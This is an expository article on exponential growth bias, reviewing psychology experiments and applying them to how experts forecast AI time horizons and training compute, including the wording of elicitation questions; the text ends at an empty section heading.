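# Exponential growth bias when experts judge how fast AI is progressing

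## Levels, growth rates and doubling times

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate exponential growth by partly treating it as linear. People with this bias may well notice that a quantity is growing fast, but they add where they should multiply, so their estimate of a later value is too low.

Psychologists and economists have mostly studied the bias with questions about savings, debts and epidemics, but it is also relevant to forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers track AI progress partly by the length of the tasks AI systems can complete and the amount of computation used to train them. Both measures have grown roughly exponentially for years, and people who have to plan around AI often ask experts to forecast them.

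### Linear and exponential growth

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially if it is multiplied by the same factor in every period. Both quantities in the table start at 1 hour and reach 2 hours after four months.

| Months from the start | Linear: gains 1 hour every 4 months | Exponential: doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
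| 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 16 | 5 | 16 |
| 20 | 6 | 32 |
| 24 | 7 | 64 |

After eight months the two differ by only an hour, and an observer with slightly noisy measurements could hardly tell them apart. After two years they differ by 57 hours.

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, review several formulas for what people believe about such growth. One, from the economists Levy and Tasoff, treats the belief as a weighted average of the two columns:

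belief = α · (exponential value) + (1 − α) · (linear value)

At α = 1 the person's forecast is correct, and at α = 0 the person expects a straight line. Someone with α = 0.5 would expect 35.5 hours after two years instead of 64. In an older formula, by Wagenaar and Sagaria, people compound but use too small an exponent. Halving the exponent would turn the 64 hours into 8. Both formulas are meant to predict people's answers, not to describe how people arrive at them.

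### Three ways to state growth

A level is a quantity's value at a stated date, such as 100 hours at the end of 2027. A growth rate is the proportional increase per unit of time, such as 26% a day or a factor of 8 a year. The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at a given growth rate.

If the level today is L0 and the doubling time is d, the level after a time t is

L(t) = L0 · 2^(t/d)

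The exponent t/d is simply the number of doublings that fit into the period. With a growth rate r per unit of time, the same level is L0 · (1 + r)^t. Setting the two expressions equal and taking logarithms gives the conversion between growth rate and doubling time:

d = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

In Schonger and Sele's experiment, one group read that a disease had infected 974 people and that the number was growing by 26% a day. Another group read that it was doubling every 3 days. These growth rates are the same, since ln 2 / ln 1.26 = 0.693 / 0.231 = 3.0. In thirty days the number doubles ten times, which multiplies it by 1,024 and gives about a million cases. A patient person can work this out without a calculator from the doubling time, but hardly anyone can from the percentage.

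The formula also gives the doubling time from two levels and the time between them. The number of doublings from L0 to L is log2(L/L0), and the doubling time is the elapsed time divided by that number. A rise from 5 hours to 40 is a factor of 8, or three doublings, so if it took a year, the doubling time was four months.

For a doubling time d in months, the yearly factor is 2^(12/d):

| Doubling time | Growth per month | Factor per year | Factor over two years |
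|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 26% | 16 | 256 |
| 4 months | 19% | 8 | 64 |
| 7 months | 10% | about 3.3 | about 11 |
| 12 months | 6% | 2 | 4 |

After two years, a quantity that doubles every 4 months will be about six times as large as one that starts at the same level and doubles every 7 months, even though the two doubling times may sound similar.

Percentages are easy to misuse when growth is this fast. A factor of 8 a year is an increase of 700%, not 800%, so r is 7. The shortcut savers use to estimate doubling time, dividing 70 by the percentage rate, is also inaccurate at this rate. It gives 1.2 months, but the true doubling time is 4 months. All of these conversions assume a constant growth rate, so if growth speeds up or slows down, a single doubling time describes only part of it.

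### Logarithmic scales

On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 32 to 64. Taking the base-2 logarithm of the growth formula shows what happens to an exponential curve on such an axis:

log2 L(t) = log2 L0 + t/d

This is the equation of a straight line that starts at a height of log2 L0 and rises by one unit every doubling time. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and an upward bend means that the growth rate is rising. If every measurement is too high by the same factor, the line moves up but its slope doesn't change, so researchers can know a doubling time fairly well while they are still unsure of the levels.

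Whether logarithmic graphs help people depends on the task. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented epidemics and asked for the number of cases on day 30. Where growth averaged 31% a day, estimates from logarithmic graphs came close to the true value and estimates from linear graphs were too low. At 36% and above, estimates were clearly worst from a linear graph whose axis ran far beyond the data. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) found that single values were harder to read from a logarithmic graph. When students in Vilnius were asked for the number of cases on one day, 86% picked the right value from a linear graph and only 42% from a logarithmic one. On the logarithmic graph, the point lay midway between the marks for 100 and 1,000,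 and many took it for 500 instead of 300. When they had to judge which of two countries a third would come to resemble, 96% were right with the logarithmic graph and 60% with the linear one. When asked to predict a number some days ahead, they guessed too low from the linear graph and too high from the logarithmic one.

### What a time horizon measures

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon as a measure of AI agents, which are AI models with software that lets them use tools and work through a task in many steps. An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, and the prediction comes from a fitted curve.

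Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They first timed skilled people on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes about 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips takes 8 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. This is an average on the logarithmic scale, so one hour and four hours average to two. In the newer set of 228 tasks, 29% have an expert's estimate instead because they lack usable human times, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

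The agent then attempts each task several times, and the researchers fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The fit finds h and β for each agent, where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. In the 2025 data, horizons at 80% success were roughly a fifth as long as those at 50%. At that ratio, an agent with a 2-hour time horizon would have an 80% chance on a 24-minute task and, because the curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, a 20% chance on a 10-hour one.

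Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025. Growth then sped up. METR (2026) estimated that the horizon grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, or one doubling every three and a half months.

A time horizon of 10 hours refers to tasks that take a person 10 hours, not to how long the agent can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate also does not apply evenly to every task of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results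 on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. Horizons also vary widely by subject. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen than for software.

Any single level is uncertain. METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks. In METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

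The trend's slope is more certain than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, reworked the data to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The slope could still be wrong if stronger people did METR's harder tasks, because the recorded times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short tasks. The analyst did not have the data to test this.

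Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential trend but question what a doubling means. They find that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time therefore does not necessarily mean steady gains in underlying ability.

### What training compute measures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* describes a FLOP as a single operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute does not include the operations the finished model performs when people use it.

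Most published figures come from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its *Estimation* defines the total as pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns from a large body of data, including the pretraining of any older model on which the new one builds. Epoch AI records fine-tuning, the later, more specialised training, in a separate column. But Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the figures, describes the total as pretraining plus fine-tuning. A question to experts should therefore state whether the total includes fine-tuning.

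When developers do not publish a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it. It can count the operations from the model's design and the amount of training data, or multiply the chips' running time by their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, the second method gives 2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion operations a second × 0.3, or about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI's 90% confidence bands range from a factor of 3 in either direction for well-documented models to a factor of 31, or about five doublings, for speculative estimates.

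Writers on compute often state growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. One order of magnitude is about 3.3 doublings. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), for example, reports both a growth rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and a doubling time of 8.5 months for record-setting models between 2016 and 2022.

### Expert elicitation

Nobody can measure next year's time horizon, so forecasters ask people who know the field. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* defines structured expert elicitation as quantifying experts' beliefs according to scientific principles, and recommends it where evidence is unsuitable or does not exist. Under the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, the organisers define the question precisely, select the experts and review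 the available evidence. They then collect probabilities or ranges in a way that limits psychological biases, and record the experts' reasons. However, *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* points out that experts cannot make up knowledge that does not exist yet.

Organisers can ask about an event or a quantity. The same authority's *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment* distinguishes the probability that no founder population of a pest will enter the EU from the number of populations that will enter. In a survey on AI, organisers might ask an event question about when AI will be able to do a certain job. When they ask a quantity question, they ask for a level. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra answered one in January 2026, when she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the time horizon at the end of the year, as she recalls in *I underestimated AI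 capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Levels for several successive dates form a trajectory.

Two experts can forecast the same date but disagree widely about the growth rate and the time horizon required. Suppose the time horizon is 20 hours today, and both experts say that AI will be able to do the job in two years. The first expects a doubling every 4 months and thinks the job requires a time horizon of 1,280 hours, which is six doublings away. The second expects a doubling every 8 months and thinks the job requires only 160 hours, which is three doublings away. If asked for a trajectory, the first would forecast 160 hours after one year and the second about 57, so a measurement at that point could show which forecast was closer.

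However, the points on a trajectory are not independent evidence, because an expert who puts the time horizon too low for 2027 will probably also put it too low for 2028. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour* makes the same point about survival curves in medicine, where analysts have to model the dependence between an expert's answers for different times.

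## How large the error is, in laypeople and in experts

The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first experiment on exponential growth bias in 1975. They showed people the values of an index in five successive years, 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what the value would be five years later. Each value is about 2.72 times the one before it. At that rate the index would reach 22,026, but 90% of the subjects gave an answer below half of that.

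Someone who kept adding the last yearly increase, 93, would have reached 613. A subject who answered 2,000 therefore expected much more growth than a straight line gives, but that answer was still too low by a factor of 11.

### Perceiving growth and extending it

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) divides the task of continuing an exponential series into two stages. In stage 1, a person works out the rule behind the numbers, including how fast they grow, and in stage 2 applies that rule to produce later values. Someone who overlooks the acceleration makes a stage 1 error, and someone who gives the third future value when asked for the fifth makes a stage 2 error.

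The distinction affects how to question experts. If they misperceive the growth rate, showing them a measured one should help. If they know the rate but make mistakes when extrapolating it, they can state the rate and let someone else do the multiplication.

Wagenaar and Timmers thought that the error lay mainly in stage 1. Their best evidence came from people who continued a series one year at a time. These people multiplied by the same factor at every step, as one should with exponential growth, but the factor was too small:

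factor used = α · (true factor)^β

In the 1975 data, α was 1 or slightly more, and β was usually below 0.2. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, a person treats the true yearly growth factor of 2.72 as 1.22 and predicts that the index will rise from 148 to only about 400 in five years. Asking people for the final value in one large step instead of year by year did not change β.

People underestimated growth more when they saw graphs instead of numbers. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) put β at about 0.20 for numbers and 0.04 for graphs. At 0.04, the same calculation takes the index from 148 to about 180 in five years, so people shown graphs perceived hardly any growth.

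The 1978 experiment tested whether more data would help. Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students in Leiden series that ran from the same first value to the same last value, but with three, five or seven values along the way. The gentlest series ran from 3 to 148 and the steepest from 5 to 2,981. The students had 20 seconds for each problem. For the gentlest series, the correct answer was about 8,100 by the researchers' calculation, and the lines they fitted to the students' answers imply these typical responses:

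| Values shown | Typical answer | Polynomial through every value | Best-fitting quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (3, 20, 148) | about 780 | 737 | 737 |
| 5 (3, 7, 20, 55, 148) | about 440 | 2,625 | 735 |
| 7 (3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148) | about 320 | 4,035 | 722 |

The students who saw more values gave lower answers. Wagenaar and Timmers estimated that, over all the series, answers were about three times as high with three values as with seven. They had expected this because they suspected that people judge growth from the first few differences between neighbouring values, which shrink when more values fill the same stretch. The fitted parameters don't quite match this explanation. β was close to zero in all three groups, so the students who saw three values were no more sensitive to the growth rate than the others, and only their α was higher. Seeing a few widely spaced numbers apparently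 gave them a general feeling that the answer would be large.

In 1979 Wagenaar and Timmers published three more experiments, in which people saw duckweed growing on a pond instead of a list of numbers. Again, those who saw more stages of the growth made worse forecasts.

If the Leiden result carries over to AI, someone who follows every new model and sees many small gains would forecast less growth than someone who checks once a year and sees a few large ones. That is a guess, since the Leiden students had only 20 seconds and no other knowledge of the subject.

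### Three formulas for the size of the error

Researchers' formulas for the bias are easiest to compare on a problem in which participants knew the growth rate. In *Perception of inflation*, Jones (1984) re-analysed such a problem from an experiment by the psychologist Keren. Canadian participants read that an object had cost $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00 in the last four years, and that inflation had been 70% a year. Keren asked them for the price 13 years later, assuming the same rate. The median answer was $20.70, while the correct answer is 3 · 1.7^13, or $2,971.

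Keren described this result with Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula. For a starting level L0, a growth rate r and a time t, it can take this form:

belief = α · L0 · (1 + r)^(βt)

β shrinks the exponent, and α partly compensates by raising the result. Keren's participants answered as if the starting price had been $5.73 instead of $3 (α = 1.91) and as if 2.43 years had passed instead of 13 (β = 0.19). Keren applied α once to the whole calculation, whereas Wagenaar and Timmers applied it at every step, so their α values are not comparable.

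The economists Stango and Zinman use a single parameter. In the form that Schonger and Sele give, their formula keeps the shrunken exponent and drops the correction:

belief = L0 · (1 + r)^((1 − θ)t)

The forecast is correct at θ = 0 and approaches zero growth as θ approaches 1. The median answer of $20.70 corresponds to θ = 0.72. Participants would have given the same answer if they had compounded correctly at 70% for only 3.6 years.

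Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, mix exponential and linear growth. For a constant growth rate, their own formula is

belief = L0 · [(1 + αr)^t + (1 − α) · r · t]

Their α measures accuracy and is unrelated to Wagenaar and Sagaria's. A person with a given α expects savings to grow as if a share α of the interest stayed in the account and compounded, while the rest was set aside and earned nothing. At α = 0 and α = 1, their formula gives the same result as Schonger and Sele's weighted average, but the two differ in between. At α = 0.5, a person would expect a time horizon of 1 hour to reach only 14.4 hours after six doublings under their formula, compared with 35.5 hours under the weighted average.

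For Keren's problem, the lowest answer this third formula can give is $30.30, at α = 0, which is the same as simple interest. More than half of the participants answered less than that, so treating the growth as linear cannot be their only mistake. Many of them may have ignored the 70% and looked only at the prices. The last increase was $1.24, and adding it 13 times to $3 gives $19.12, which is close to the median.

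Levy and Tasoff still have good reasons to prefer their formula. Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula implies that a biased person will underestimate growth even after a single period, before anything compounds, but in Levy and Tasoff's survey of a representative sample of Americans, three quarters of participants got such questions exactly right. About a third ignored compounding completely, which Levy and Tasoff's formula covers with α = 0. The median α was 0.6, and 96% of participants were below 1. Participants answered online, were paid for accuracy, and could use a calculator or ask friends.

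A person with α = 0.6 would answer about $297 to Keren's question, a tenth of the correct price. In the long run, their forecasts grow exponentially at 0.6 times the true rate. If a quantity doubles every 4 months, they would forecast long-run growth of 60% every 4 months, a doubling time of almost 6 months.

Some low answers in the survey came from errors other than neglected compounding. On questions about the value of an account that receives a fixed payment every period, a third of the answers were lower than the sum of the payments, before any interest.

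### Quadratic instead of exponential curves

All three formulas assume that people at least partly use some version of compounding. Jones doubted this. Keren's participants knew the starting price, the rate and the number of years, and had no reason to calculate with other values. Jones thought they never made an exponential calculation, but saw a curve getting steeper and continued it as the simplest such curve, a quadratic. In a quadratic series, the increases grow by the same amount each period.

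The best-fitting quadratic passes within 3 cents of each of Keren's four prices. Thirteen years later it gives $55.40, compared with $2,971 for the exponential. The quadratic's figure is still well above the median answer, but Jones argued that people estimate the quadratic imperfectly and usually guess a little below it.

Keren also tested Israelis, who had lived through high inflation. Jones reasoned that they would have learned from this that prices can rise faster than quadratically. The Israelis' answers were above the quadratic values, while the Canadians' were below them, but the Israelis' answers were still too low.

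The Leiden experiment counts against the idea that people fit polynomials. Wagenaar and Timmers set out to test an early version of this idea, in which people fit a polynomial through every value they see. If people did this, their answers would rise steeply with the number of values, as in the third column of the table above, but the answers fell. Jones's later version, in which people fit a quadratic however many values they see, does not predict that rise. But it does not explain the fall either, because the best-fitting quadratic gives nearly the same answer for three, five and seven values.

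More recent evidence suggests that people sometimes see exponential growth as quadratic. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to continue linear and exponential trends in scatterplots, either by pointing or by giving a number. People continued the linear trends precisely and with almost no bias, but they continued noisy exponential trends too low, whichever way they answered. The researchers could explain the answers by assuming that people use the data well but occasionally mistake a noisy exponential for a quadratic. The bias was smaller when people saw a clean curve instead of scattered points.

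Measurements of AI progress look more like the noisy plots. Individual time horizon estimates are uncertain by a factor of two or more, and over a short period an exponential and a quadratic can both fit such data. Confusing the two leads to large errors only when someone extends the curve.

### What stands without the 1975 study

In 1979, Jones pointed out a weakness in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiment. They never told the subjects what rule had produced the numbers. Without a stated rule, Jones argued, no continuation is more correct than any other, so 22,026 is only one possible answer. The same objection applies to the Leiden experiment, in which the students learned only that the process would go on "uninhibited".

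This is a fair point about the word "correct", but some continuations are still more plausible than others. The best-fitting quadratic for 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 describes those numbers poorly, giving a value below zero for the second year, when the index was 7.

*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) also criticises the 1975 study, as an example of flawed research that may become self-fulfilling. If the study is unsound, the Leiden experiments are weaker evidence too, because they use the same kind of series and the same formula.

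People underestimate exponential growth even when they are told the growth rate. Keren told participants the rate, and their median answer was still less than a hundredth of the correct one. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that Americans saw the spread of the coronavirus as largely linear. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* reports that those participants knew the number of infected people and the doubling time when they predicted the next 15 days. In McKenzie and Liersch's *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years. Levy and Tasoff's survey also found the bias, although it gave respondents the interest rates and paid them for accuracy.

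These later results also weaken the claim that the error lies mainly in stage 1. Participants who know the growth rate or the doubling time don't have to infer it from a series, yet they still make errors. Most of Levy and Tasoff's participants could apply a rate over one period but went wrong when they had to apply it repeatedly. A good part of the error therefore arises in stage 2, when people extend a rate they already know, although they may well also misperceive growth when they have to infer it from numbers or a graph. Asking experts for growth rates and calculating the levels for them would remove the stage 2 error.

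### Whether expertise protects

Few studies compare experts and laypeople directly. *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth* (Christandl and Fetchenhauer, 2009) reports four experiments in which both groups estimated the effects of economic growth. In one question, participants had to give the total rise in national income after 25 years of 5% annual growth. The correct answer is 238.64%, since 1.05^25 is 3.3864.

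Between 88.9% and 92.1% of participants answered too low, according to a passage from the paper quoted by the economics website Econlib (2009). Only 10% to 15% gave an answer between half and twice the correct value. Simple addition (25 times 5%) gives 125%, which lies inside that range, so roughly three quarters of participants or more answered lower than addition would have produced. As with Keren's prices, linear thinking explains only part of the shortfall. Christandl and Fetchenhauer attribute the low answers to several unsuitable calculation methods common among participants.

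Experts did better than laypeople in these experiments, but they also clearly underestimated growth whenever the rate was above 1%. Paying participants for accuracy made no difference. People who enjoy thinking hard gave better answers, and both groups did slightly better when the question was about a financial investment instead of the economy.

Mathematical knowledge seems to help, though not reliably. Ciccione and colleagues found a smaller bias in people who knew more mathematics. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues found no difference between people with more and less mathematical education at the start of their experiment, but the intervention helped the better educated more. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a systematic review, cites studies that found the bias even in people with advanced mathematical education. General education appears to offer even less protection,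 since Levy and Tasoff found no correlation between α and either education or age.

The findings may be mixed partly because people who understand compounding don't always use it. A mathematician can work out 1.7^13 but may not try when asked for a quick estimate.

Familiarity with a fast-growing quantity also helps only a little. In Keren's experiments, Israelis underestimated prices less than Canadians did, but their estimates were still too low. Hutzler and colleagues tested volunteers during the Covid-19 pandemic, when exponential growth was constantly in the news, yet found large underestimates.

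### Overconfidence and calculators

Experts who knew that their intuition was poor could use a calculator. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, tested whether people know when their intuition is poor. They gave 96 students in California 32 questions about growing assets, without calculators or time limits, and paid them up to $25 based on the accuracy of one randomly chosen answer. Before answering for money, the students stated how much they would pay to receive the correct answer to each question.

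Students without help earned $11.33 on average, so the correct answer was worth about $13.67 to them, but they offered only $5.70 for it. By this measure, 86% of the students were overconfident, and those with the lowest α tended to be the most overconfident. The average α was 0.65, only slightly better than in the general-population sample.

Some of the students received a spreadsheet. They had been willing to pay an average of $4.59 for it, but it did not significantly improve their answers.

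In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) examined why tools help less than expected. They distinguished arithmetic problems, which a calculator solves, from conceptual ones, such as not knowing what to calculate. Business students with good financial knowledge answered 14 questions in their heads, then answered them again with a pocket calculator. After each answer, they estimated the probability that it was within 10% of the correct value. The easiest questions were about the growth of a single investment, and the hardest were about a savings plan with yearly payments.

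The students strongly overestimated the accuracy of their unaided answers. They also offered too much for the calculator on average, and the amount had little to do with how much it helped. They wanted it most when a question felt difficult, but many of the difficult questions were conceptual, and a calculator helps little with those. *Exponential Growth Bias in an Inflationary World* (Foltice, 2025) found a significant bias in a broader sample of 354 American adults, both with and without calculators. The bias was larger for questions about inflation than for questions about savings.

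An expert's confidence is therefore weak evidence that the expert has allowed for compounding. Letting experts use a calculator is not enough either, because they may not notice that the question calls for one. Organisers of an elicitation can ask for the growth rate, do the calculation themselves and show the expert the result.

### How far this applies to AI experts

None of these samples consisted of AI experts. Most were students or members of the public, and Christandl and Fetchenhauer's experts answered questions about economic growth.

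People who work on AI may make a smaller error because many of them have advanced training in mathematics. They also regularly see progress plotted on logarithmic graphs, which reduced the bias in Ciccione and colleagues' experiment, and they can spend hours on a forecast instead of 20 seconds.

On the other hand, their forecasts can involve a lot of compounding. Christandl and Fetchenhauer's 25 years of economic growth amount to fewer than two doublings. The index in the 1975 study had to double about seven times in the five years people were asked about, and Keren's price about ten times in 13 years. A time horizon that doubles every 4 months will double six times in two years. Even a mild bias matters over six doublings. Under Levy and Tasoff's formula, a person with α = 0.9 would expect growth by a factor of about 48 instead of 64.

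Jones's objection is also more serious for AI forecasts than it was for the laboratory experiments. Keren told people to assume a constant rate, but nobody can promise an AI expert that the current doubling time will last. An expert who predicts a low level for 2028 may have failed to compound, or may have compounded correctly and expect progress to slow down. We cannot tell which from the level alone, and we cannot use the experiments on laypeople to estimate how common each case is among AI experts.

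## Asking for a level, a growth rate, a doubling time or a date

An organiser who wants a forecast of the time horizon can ask for it in four ways. Suppose that the longest time horizon of any AI agent is 20 hours today, and that an expert expects it to double every 4 months for the next two years. The expert could express this belief in answer to any of these questions:

| Form | Model wording | This expert's answer |
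|---|---|---|
| Level | What will the longest 50% time horizon of any released AI agent be two years from today, in hours? | 1,280 hours |
| Growth rate | By what factor will the longest 50% time horizon grow per year, on average, over the next two years? | 8 |
| Doubling time | How many months will the longest 50% time horizon take to double, on average, over the next two years? | 4 months |
| Date | When will the longest 50% time horizon first reach 1,280 hours? | Two years from today |

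A real questionnaire would also name the measure, such as METR's, and give calendar dates.

This expert thinks in doubling times, so the question about the doubling time needs no arithmetic. To give the growth rate, the expert has to see that three doublings fit into a year and work out 2 · 2 · 2. To give the date, the expert divides 1,280 by 20, recognises 64 as six doublings and multiplies six by 4 months. To give the level, the expert divides 24 months by 4 and then doubles 20 six times. Someone who thinks in yearly factors would find the growth rate question easiest, and the organisers could convert the answer.

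Estimating the date takes about as many steps as estimating the level, but a mistake about the growth rate changes the date less. If the expert thinks the doubling time is 5 months when it is actually 4, the estimated date moves from 24 months away to 30, and the estimated level falls from 1,280 hours to about 560.

A date question is only this simple if the threshold is a number. An expert asked "When will AI be able to run a research project?" must also decide how long a time horizon the job requires. The organisers should accept "never" as an answer, because an expert may expect growth to stop before AI reaches the threshold.

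### Cases or days

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) compared similar wordings for an epidemic. In late March 2020, when Switzerland had closed its schools and most shops, 459 students at Swiss universities took part online. None studied mathematics, engineering or a natural science. The researchers paid each student 10 francs regardless of their answers and asked them not to use calculators.

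Every student solved three problems about a country with 974 infected people. In the fast problem, the number grew by 26% a day, or doubled every 3 days. In the slow problem, it grew by 9% a day, or doubled every 8 days. The third problem was about measures such as hand-washing and social distancing, which would cut the growth from the fast rate to the slow one.

Half of the students read growth rates and the other half read doubling times. In each half, some students estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others estimated how long it would take until a million people were infected. For the third problem, they estimated the cases avoided or the time gained. The table gives the median answers and, in brackets, the share of students who underestimated the growth or the benefit of slowing it:

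| Problem | Correct answer | Growth rate, cases | Doubling time, cases | Growth rate, time | Doubling time, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | about 1 million cases, or 30 days | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) | 30 days (42%) | 30 days (21%) |
| Slow growth | about 13,000 cases, or 80 days | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) | 90 days (54%) | 80 days (28%) |
| Cutting the growth | about 985,000 cases avoided, or 50 days gained | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) | 60 days (44%) | 50 days (36%) |

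The fast problem involves ten doublings. The median answer was 15,000 cases, or about four doublings, when growth was described as "26% a day", and 256,000, or about eight doublings, when it was described as doubling "every 3 days". The change in wording therefore removed most of the error measured in doublings, although 256,000 is only a quarter of the correct number.

Asking for a time helped more. Someone who thinks that 974 cases will become 15,000 in 30 days should expect the millionth case after about 76 days, but the median answer from students who read the growth rate and estimated a time was 30 days. So the errors didn't look smaller only because days vary less than case numbers do.

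There is still reason to doubt that these students understood the growth. Hardly anyone can work out in their head how long a quantity growing by 26% a day takes to grow a thousandfold. Their three medians were 30, 90 and 60 days, or one, three and two months, so many of them may have guessed a round number of months, and a month happens to be right for the fast problem. The students who read doubling times had medians of 30, 80 and 50 days, all exactly right, which looks much more like calculation. Growing from 974 to a million takes about ten doublings, which is 30 days in the fast problem and 80 in the slow one, a difference of 50.

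The epidemiologist Kucharski explains in *Exponentially counterintuitive* that counting doublings helps because people handle linear growth well. When cases grow exponentially, the number of doublings grows linearly with time.

The third problem was the hardest in the versions about cases. Its correct answer is the difference between the answers to the other two, but most students gave a smaller number than their own answers implied. In a later analysis of the same data, Schonger and Sele found that the size of this shortfall depended strongly on the order of the problems. When the third problem came first, students' answers were about 0.37 times the difference between their other two answers if they read growth rates, and 0.14 times if they read doubling times. When it came last, the figures were 0.69 and 0.81. Students apparently needed to think about each growth path separately before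 they could compare them.

Experts can make the same mistake when answering questions about AI policy. Suppose an organiser wants to know how much a chip shortage would reduce the time horizon reached in two years. If the shortage lengthened the doubling time from 4 months to 8, the time horizon would be 160 hours instead of 1,280. An expert estimating that difference directly might well greatly underestimate it. It is safer to ask for the doubling time with and without the shortage and calculate the difference.

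Most of the students seemed to know about the bias. At the end, they saw the fast problem again and guessed how the other participants had answered it. Among those who estimated cases, 83% of the students who read growth rates and 91% of those who read doubling times thought that most others had answered too low. Yet they had made the same error themselves. They may have thought they were exceptions, or the question may have made them suspect a bias they hadn't considered before.

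### Falling quantities

Timmers and Wagenaar had tried another remedy in the 1970s, presenting growth as a decline. Population growth, for example, reduces the area of land per person, and rising prices reduce the amount of petrol a dollar buys. Inverted this way, the index from the 1975 study falls from 22,026 to 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, and five years later it is 3. Many people find a fall from 403 to 3 easier to believe than a rise from 148 to 22,026.

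*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* tested 35 students in Utrecht on 21 falling series, with 30 seconds for each. Those who predicted the value five years later had a median β between 0.54 and 0.65, compared with about 0.20 for rising numbers, and the best quarter of them gave roughly correct answers.

The other students estimated when the series would reach a certain level, and they did even better. The correct answer was always 1980, and even the later answers, at the upper quartile, were 1980 or 1982. This second piece of evidence for asking about dates is weak, because a student who settled on 1980 could have repeated it all 21 times and always been right.

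The improvement was smaller with graphs. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 27 students pairs of curves, one steepening and one flattening, that would reach the edge of the picture at the same time. In 67% of cases, the students thought the flattening curve would get there first. A flattening curve has already covered most of the distance, so people have less left to imagine.

For AI, this remedy suits quantities that have a natural inverse. For example, an organiser could ask about the price of a fixed amount of computation instead of the amount a fixed sum buys. The time horizon has no natural inverse. An organiser could still ask how many pieces a person would have to cut a 1,280-hour project into so that each was no longer than the time horizon. In the example above, the answer would be 64 today and one in two years. But experts would find this quantity unfamiliar, and they might forget that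 the agent would fail at about half of the pieces.

### Logarithmic graphs and what they cost

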